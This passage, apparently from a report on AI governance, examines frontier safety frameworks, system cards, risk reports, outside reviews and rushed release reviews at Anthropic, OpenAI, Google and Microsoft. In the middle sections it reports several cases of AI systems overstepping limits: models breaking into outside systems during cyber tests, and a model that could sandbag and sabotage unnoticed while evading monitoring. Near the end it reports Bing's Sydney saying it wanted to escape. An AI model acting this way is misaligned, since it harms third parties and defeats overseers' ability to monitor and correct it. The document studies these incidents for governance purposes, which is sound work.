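Claude Opus 4.6 shows why this is hard to police. One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold in version 3.0 and kept only a higher one. Nothing shows that the incentive influenced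 the decision. Anthropic also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had committed to do for models clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5. Still, outsiders had to rely on the company's own judgment of a close call in which it had a large stake.

Some frameworks contain clauses about competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are fairly good because OpenAI could not use the clause in secret without breaking it. But safeguards stronger than a reckless competitor's may still be weak, and if several companies adopt such clauses, the others will measure their safeguards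 against those of the least careful one. Stelling and colleagues warn of this collective weakening. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 also allows risk relative to competitors to inform release decisions.

Finally, a company can keep a threshold but change the response it triggers. Anthropic made the best-known change of this kind, and Meta has made one too. In Meta's framework, the response to a model at the high-risk level was originally "Do not release". In the 2026 version, it is "Deploy with mitigations", provided Meta has validated that the mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta stated this change plainly in its changelog.

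### Anthropic's pause commitment

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to scale up models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The policy called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 required stricter protection against misuse and theft than ASL-2.

Anthropic had already begun to soften the commitment in October 2024. Under version 2.0, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", for example with temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision. Anthropic did keep part of the pause, promising to halt the training of comparably capable models until it had met the ASL-3 security standard.

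An escape clause widened at the same time. Williams and Freund trace it to the first version, under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it might do so if another developer was passing, or about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, replaced the general pause commitment with a narrower one. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The more demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry.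 In exchange, Anthropic began publishing risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments.

Anthropic gave several reasons besides the collective action problem. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else that a threshold mattered. American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. One company might be unable to implement the highest safeguards alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strongest security level "currently not possible". Anthropic had left its levels beyond ASL-3 largely undefined. It could have defined them so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

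Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They argued that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise nobody would keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

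They took the objections seriously, however. Because of the pause commitment, releasing an unsafe model would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have given governments a credible signal of the danger. Describing the risk as unacceptable in a report while justifying release would not have the same effect. Other companies could cite Anthropic when weakening their own frameworks. Some people complained that Anthropic had let the commitment look more binding than it was, while others argue that it was stronger than the company now suggests.

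The critics have the better argument on one point, the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and had to justify lowering them. Now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Even allowing for the escape clause, this greatly changes what the company must explain. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the situation Anthropic fears, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones press on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic removed the commitment before facing that choice, so nobody learned whether it would have held.

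Later versions strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. Version 3.1 confirmed that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, though it has no duty to. It also clarified that the threshold for automated research requires AI to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, a harder test than doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to request external review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Under version 3.4, from July, a model also meets the research threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This trigger is fairly definite, but meeting it mostly leads to security, monitoring and testing projects, with no requirement to stop.

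### What happened when models reached thresholds

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the clearest success. In May 2025 the company activated them for the relevant models as a precaution, mainly against chemical and biological weapons. They included classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards and that it has worked to improve them since.

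The same month, however, Anthropic narrowed what the ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Earlier it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic disclosed the change in a published redline and called it minor, but it made the standard easier to meet just as the standard took effect. Anthropic also says it could put the safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, so the episode's success shows only that a threshold can work when the safeguards it requires are affordable.

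GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. For that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that takes harmful actions on its own, before large-scale internal use. But the framework describes the risk in terms of models that could get around OpenAI's safeguards "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. It is therefore unclear whether every High cyber model needs these safeguards or only a highly autonomous one. A stated trigger should make a breach plain, but with this wording OpenAI and a critic could disagree about whether there was one.

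OpenAI's Astra, the first model to reach a Critical threshold, is the best test so far. The 2025 framework required safeguards during development, and it also required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level.

OpenAI did pause some training, but the threshold was only part of the reason. In the summer of 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Afterward, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said that the pause included some training for Astra and that its purpose was to harden the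 company's training systems after the incident.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of workloads did not yet meet the new standard and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Smaller-scale training continued during the hold, and OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28.

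Whether OpenAI complied depends on how one reads the halt clause. The halt lasts only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI listed its stricter controls in the same announcement that raised the possibility of a Critical rating. Read literally, the clause could therefore require only a very short halt. OpenAI also waited until September 1 to declare the threshold met, and by then it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. This sequence does not clearly violate the framework's text, but most people would expect much more from the words "halt further development".

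OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after it first raised the possibility of a Critical rating. The release was broad, but OpenAI restricted the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned a later program for defensive users, Daybreak Blue. It also monitored the model's tool use for unauthorized actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

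The evidence for the safeguards came mostly from OpenAI's own tests. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, run with production safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI concluded that the overall risk was low enough. Because the framework contains no risk threshold, outsiders have no figure for judging whether a 91.5% refusal rate was enough.

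The threshold did change what OpenAI did, since the company extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use once it suspected a Critical rating. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. But the framework had no Critical standard written in advance, so OpenAI decided what would count as adequate when the model was already finished or nearly finished. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical levels. On September 1 OpenAI was still applying the 2025 definition, so the update it had expected to make beforehand came too late for the first model that needed it.

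## Impact assessments, model cards and system cards

When a developer decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, outsiders usually learn the reasons from a document the developer wrote. Frontier safety governance therefore depends heavily on system cards and risk reports. Responsible-AI governance relied similarly on impact assessments, bias audits and model cards, and researchers have since checked what some of those documents achieved.

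### How a document becomes paperwork

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known account of symbolic compliance by studying American employment discrimination law. The law banned discrimination but didn't specify what employers had to do, so they wrote policies and set up grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Judges began to accept these structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination. The legal scholar Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy law, where trainings, audits and paper trails came to pass for compliance. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that audit firms, standards bodies and investors will turn AI auditing law into company projects too.

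An impact assessment can become mere paperwork even when everyone involved is honest. The company chooses what the assessment covers, so it can leave out awkward products or questions. Staff may write it after managers have decided to launch, when it can only describe the decision. The people who judge the risk work for the company that wants to launch. And the readers, such as customers, job applicants or journalists, usually have no power to delay or change anything. This last problem probably matters most, because even an honest and thorough assessment achieves little if nobody who reads it can act on it.

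Social media companies may be going through this now. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) traces the rise of the teams that deal with abuse on online platforms. By the mid-2010s the biggest companies had hundreds of such employees and thousands of contractors. Companies have lately been firing these staff and removing safety features. Citron and Waldman argue that the field is narrowing to compliance rather than collapsing, and that paperwork has replaced the collaborations that once pushed for safer products. Citron's years of advising technology companies and Waldman's field research are good evidence of how the work changed, but they cannot show how much extra harm followed.

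### New York's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote has had to commission an independent audit every year, post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and sex:

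Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.75. By a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for bias audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

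Nobody can tell whether the roughly 95% of employers with no posted audit broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no posted audit might have no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

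In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the 0.8 test, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias, so a bad ratio doesn't violate it, but employers have a reason not to publish one because it could help someone sue under federal law.

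The students searched only about four months after the law took effect, and the sample leaned toward employers of Cornell University graduates, so compliance may differ elsewhere. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Enforcement relied on complaints, and applicants who cannot tell whether the law covers a tool have little basis for complaining.

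### Audits and model cards without consequences

Auditors elsewhere had the same trouble getting companies to act. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) surveyed 152 people, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit of an AI system. About 80% of the auditors had recommended at least one change that was never made, though this does not show how often companies ignore auditors. Of 43 auditors, 28 lacked a commitment from the audited company to fix problems within a set time, and 23 lacked the power to require changes before launch. Some interviewees said that company lawyers resisted audits because not knowing about a problem offered some legal protection.

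Hiring an outside auditor does not ensure independent judgment. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that other industries have long had auditors whose judgment suffered because the audited company chose and paid them.

Internal review has stopped at least one product. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after finding that it discriminated against women, as the press reported in 2018. The finding evidently reached people who could cancel the tool, and canceling it was relatively easy because Amazon did not yet depend on it.

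Model cards are voluntary and much more common than audits. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than half of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 had a card, but the 32,111 that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study used keywords to detect which sections each card included.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
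|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly wrote down what they already knew from building the model and left out the parts that take extra work or make the model look worse. Software automatically filled in about 85% of the environmental sections. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, and downloads rose moderately compared with similar models. Describing a model therefore takes little time and may increase its downloads. Testing it for harm takes far more work, which may explain why the limitations and evaluation sections are so often missing.

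Many of these cards came from individuals and small groups, so they are weak evidence about large companies. But later studies found a similar imbalance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards on Hugging Face and found that more than 90% described the model's architecture, while only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model reaches its answers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often warn that a model may produce harmful content without explaining how anyone tested it.

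### Why good paperwork and weak safeguards can coexist

Burnat and Davidson (2026) built an economic model of this situation in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. A vendor chooses how easy its AI system is to audit and how much to spend on mitigation, meaning work that actually reduces harm. Customers buy only if the system meets a minimum standard of auditability, such as a procurement checklist. After buying, they decide how closely to monitor it. A regulator can punish the vendor only when evidence of harm turns up.

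The vendor meets the checklist and stops there, because more openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely. It then chooses a level of mitigation:

Mitigation = (P ÷ c) × (H + A)

P is the size of the penalty, and c is how quickly mitigation becomes expensive. H is the pressure from evidence that the vendor's records and the customer's monitoring might produce, and A is the extra pressure from independent audits. If switching to another vendor is expensive, customers gain little from discovering a problem, so they monitor less, which reduces H and therefore mitigation.

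In the worked example, harm has a probability of 0.6 if the vendor does nothing, and preventing all of it would be worth the cost to society. When switching is very expensive and there are no independent audits, the vendor reduces the probability only to 0.37. Cheaper switching lowers it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The vendor passes the same checklist in all three cases. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when a vendor meets the visible standard but mitigates less than would be best for society.

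These numbers are illustrative, so the sizes of the effects mean little. The useful result is that signals can be cheaper than safety, and that a vendor can rationally stop at the signal without intending to deceive. The model also supports remedies such as audit rights that the vendor cannot limit, incident reports to a regulator, and liability that depends on the harm itself.

The part about customers probably applies least well to frontier AI. In the model, customers monitor because they bear some of the harm. A catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developer, so making it easy to switch between developers would do little to prevent one. Prevention would therefore depend more on independent audits and liability.

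### What system cards report

Anthropic proposed federal legislation under which developers would summarize their evaluation procedures in system cards, as well as the results and safeguards, and update the cards after substantial changes to the model. Outsiders can use such a card to question the developer's conclusion if the card describes the tests well enough.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It checks them against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard designed to be impossible to satisfy without giving real information. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and seven were not even partly met by any. None of the reports gave an example test question or specified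 what result would have changed the company's conclusion. The three were among the most detailed reports available, so the typical report at the time was probably worse. They also predate the standard, so later reports may be better.

The o3 report shows how much a result can depend on one choice in a test's design. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The single-answer version may have been too easy to reveal the improvement. This looks like a limitation of the test rather than concealment, because OpenAI had disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommended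 method only after the o3 report. The disclosure also let outsiders see why the two results differed.

In its report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. In the virology test, however, the experts had faced the harder format. Readers of the report would have seen steady improvement, but not that the model performed at about expert level on these tests.

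A complete card can still describe poor tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing, even though the score measures only the documentation.

### Late cards and narrow scopes

Developers also decide which releases need a new card. In February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own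 card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, which would mean that the public used an undocumented frontier model for seven days, but Google's replies do not settle this.

xAI narrowed the scope of its 50% limit on dishonesty a week after publishing it in August 2025. According to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on the MASK benchmark, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. An employer in New York could use much the same argument to decide that its hiring tool did not need an audit.

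Disclosure varies widely between companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators covering training data, computing, testing, use and impact. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI, those two disclosed nothing about their models' risks or the steps they took to reduce them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very high one.

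The fall from 58 to 40 is partly due to changes in measurement. The 2025 edition used revised indicators and added new companies. Researchers also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training.

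Many indicators have little to do with safety, so a low score is not direct evidence of unsafe models. More relevant to safety, companies publish plenty of test results but often too little about their methods for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model may simply remember the answers. Outside pressure worked better in 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit reports and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

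### Reports required by law

California's Senate Bill 53 gives these documents some legal weight by requiring large developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. A California Assembly analysis of a 2025 draft noted that the bill set no particular standards for the content. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. New York's hiring law similarly requires employers to disclose bias but not to correct it.

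The two laws differ in coverage. Whether SB 53 applies depends on how much computing power a developer uses, so a frontier company has much less room than an employer to decide that the law does not apply to it. It has more room to decide what to promise. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document for legal compliance, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company may be willing to promise more when a court cannot hold it to the promise, but then only the weaker document is legally enforceable.

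Publication can still expose a company to challenge. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog, responded by accusing OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the model lacked the long-range autonomy that would have made the extra safeguards necessary, according to its tests and its Safety Advisory Group's judgment. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The card allowed the Midas Project to make a specific accusation, but no independent body could resolve the dispute before the release.

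System cards have limited influence on the releases they accompany, because they usually appear at launch. The tests behind them can affect a release earlier, as when OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities. A company may also document a problem and still fail to prevent it. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that a contractor had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task, and notes that earlier system cards had described both.

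### Risk reports and outside reviewers

A risk report is less tied to a launch than a system card is. Anthropic published its first risk report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and its second, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. The second report's section on misalignment lists ways the assessment could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes a review by Claude itself, which may catch mistakes but is far from an independent audit.

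Periodic reports give a company a chance to correct itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, explains that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. Anthropic also revised its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the classifiers meant to block help with such weapons had been off for eleven months of exchanges between models and contractors. Anthropic had missed this gap when it wrote the February report. It deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but its assurance about a safeguard was wrong for months without any outsider knowing.

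Outside reviewers have caught errors too. In the February report, Anthropic used a survey of how its staff used its models as evidence that the risk from automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed with it because later tests and the absence of any reported automation supported it. METR published its review in May, too late to affect the model's release but early enough to improve the next assessment.

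Preparing for a review can also reveal mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of unauthorized access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how staff assembling records for METR then found transcripts the search had missed, which revealed a fourth case. Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

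The independence of these reviews depends on their terms. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). METR reviewed parts of it anyway, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report for the misalignment section (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. A company with such a veto can keep a review private, as New York employers could with audits they had paid for.

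In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its results, and evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. This access is considerably better than reviewing a finished document, because reviewers can look for evidence the company left out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found in July that leading developers' frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

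METR had extensive non-public data for its next review, which covered the August report's section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected the findings. METR published its assessment on November 5, almost four months after July 15, the date the report covered. It could not overrule Anthropic's reading of the threshold.

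## Release reviews in a race to launch

A system card usually describes a decision the company has already made in a release review. Google and Microsoft both had responsible-AI reviews when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Within four months, each had released a chatbot despite warnings from some of its own staff. Testers at OpenAI, whose reviews also cover catastrophic risks, have complained about deadlines.

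### The parts of a release review

If reviews are voluntary, a team can avoid one by not submitting its product. In early 2023, ethics reviews of Google's products and features were almost entirely voluntary, two employees told Bloomberg (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, Insurance Journal, 2023). Google did require reviews for research papers, for Google Cloud's releases and customer deals, and for AI research in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children.

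Testers then look for problems. They need roughly the model that customers will get, and enough time to find a fault, wait for a repair and check that it worked. A week may be enough to find a fault but is often too short for the rest.

After the review, someone decides whether to release the model. According to Sun Journal, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives a scorecard of risks and advises the company's leaders, so the leaders have the authority to stop a release. A chief executive or a board may also overrule whoever decides. This can be reasonable, since reviewers can be too cautious and may not see the downsides of a delay. It becomes a problem when the person who can overrule the reviewers is also responsible for the launch date, or when the reviewers' objection is left out of the record before it reaches top leadership.

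A launch date fixed in advance limits what reviewers can achieve. Suppose testing ends on a Friday, the launch is on Monday, and the reviewers find a fault that takes a month to repair. They can ask executives to delay the launch and break a promise to customers and partners, or they can suggest something that can be done over the weekend, such as a disclaimer, a filter or a smaller audience. Most people would suggest the disclaimer. The company still formally decides on Monday whether to launch, but in practice the reviewers are only advising on how to do it.

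*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and describes a similar process. Ethical oversight stays in place but loses its influence on decisions, partly because development cycles get shorter and reviewers lack the power to escalate concerns. Unlike ethics washing, this can happen in a company that is sincere about its ethical commitments. The study relies on public documents and reports, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

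### Bard

Google announced the chatbot Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, three people told The New York Times, whose report appears in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

After ChatGPT's success, Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022. Google already scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for the public. That month Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, told the group that some compromises might be necessary. Child safety would still need a score of 100%, but a fairness score of "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough to launch, instead of 99%. A required score evidently gives little protection if the people who run the review can lower it when the schedule tightens.

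Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of research and safety executives to fast-track AI projects because the chief executive was pushing hard to release them. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Gennai summed up the message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

One employee who tried Bard before its launch called it "a pathological liar", and another reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February, an employee pleaded against launching it in a post to an internal message group, which nearly 7,000 people saw.

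In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the release. According to people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks, and that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. She had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and they approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

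The two sides disagree about whether Gennai softened the risks, but they seem to agree that the reviewers had no say in whether to launch. By Gennai's account, this was because Google called Bard an experiment. Employees said Google's leaders also expected the public to forgive the faults of a product with that label.

Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates, so the objections probably did shape the launch. Some employees also thought the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The reports rely heavily on current and former staff who chose to talk to journalists, who are more likely than others to be unhappy. But Gennai's replies support the main point, that the reviewers could describe the risks but not stop the launch.

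### Bing Chat and the joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a stronger arrangement on paper, a joint Deployment Safety Board they set up in 2021. Microsoft says the companies defined capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model is first released or later used in a product, and that GPT-4 went through this process. The board therefore used these thresholds two years before the first safety framework.

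In 2022, however, Microsoft bypassed the board and tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without its approval. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes a New Yorker investigation, says that OpenAI had advised against the test and that the users didn't know about it. A Microsoft spokesman first told The New York Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

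Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023. The company's Office of Responsible AI set its rules, but five current and former employees told the Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce them. Ethics experts working on the chatbot asked what data OpenAI had used to build its systems and got no answer. Natasha Crampton, who led the office, replied that experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing and that key people had access to the training data.

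Microsoft's partner OpenAI had also warned it about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. But *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) describes a leaked recording in which executives told an ethics team, which Microsoft closed in March, that the chief executive wanted OpenAI's technology in Microsoft products as fast as possible.

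Problems appeared within days. In a long conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and said it wanted to escape the search engine, according to Fortune (2023). Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns because the chatbot tended to go wrong in long ones.

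Microsoft had released Bing Chat only to a limited group. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi, who defended testing on the public by telling Axios, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." He was partly right, since testers may not think of everything that thousands of users will try. But users in India had already complained about similar behavior in November 2022. Microsoft told Semafor that what it learned in India had helped shape the new Bing, yet its analysis apparently missed some of these cases. Testing on the public is useful only if the complaints reach the people deciding on the next release.

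In March a Microsoft technology executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. Microsoft could fix Bing Chat quickly because it ran the chatbot itself, and the damage was mostly embarrassment. The argument is much weaker for catastrophic risks. A company can't limit the length of conversations with a stolen copy of its model, or take back advice that helped someone make a weapon.

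OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the India test. Fortune (2024) reports that Toner said Altman gave them inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* says the India test was one of the reasons the directors briefly fired Altman in 2023.

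More came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman went to trial. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her that the legal department saw no need for a new model to go through the safety board (Peters, in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reports. Musk owns a competitor, so the lawyer's claim deserves some caution, but Murati was under oath. If her testimony is accurate, a powerful enough person could decide that a product didn't need OpenAI's review, as was the case with Google's voluntary reviews.

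### Shorter testing at OpenAI

Testers had up to six months to evaluate GPT-4 before its release, according to Windows Central. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, they had nine days according to Fortune (2024), or one week according to other reports. OpenAI had set a May launch date, and its leaders reportedly pressed the safety team to rush through a new testing protocol to meet it. A source told The Washington Post that invitations to the launch party went out before testing began (Windows Central).

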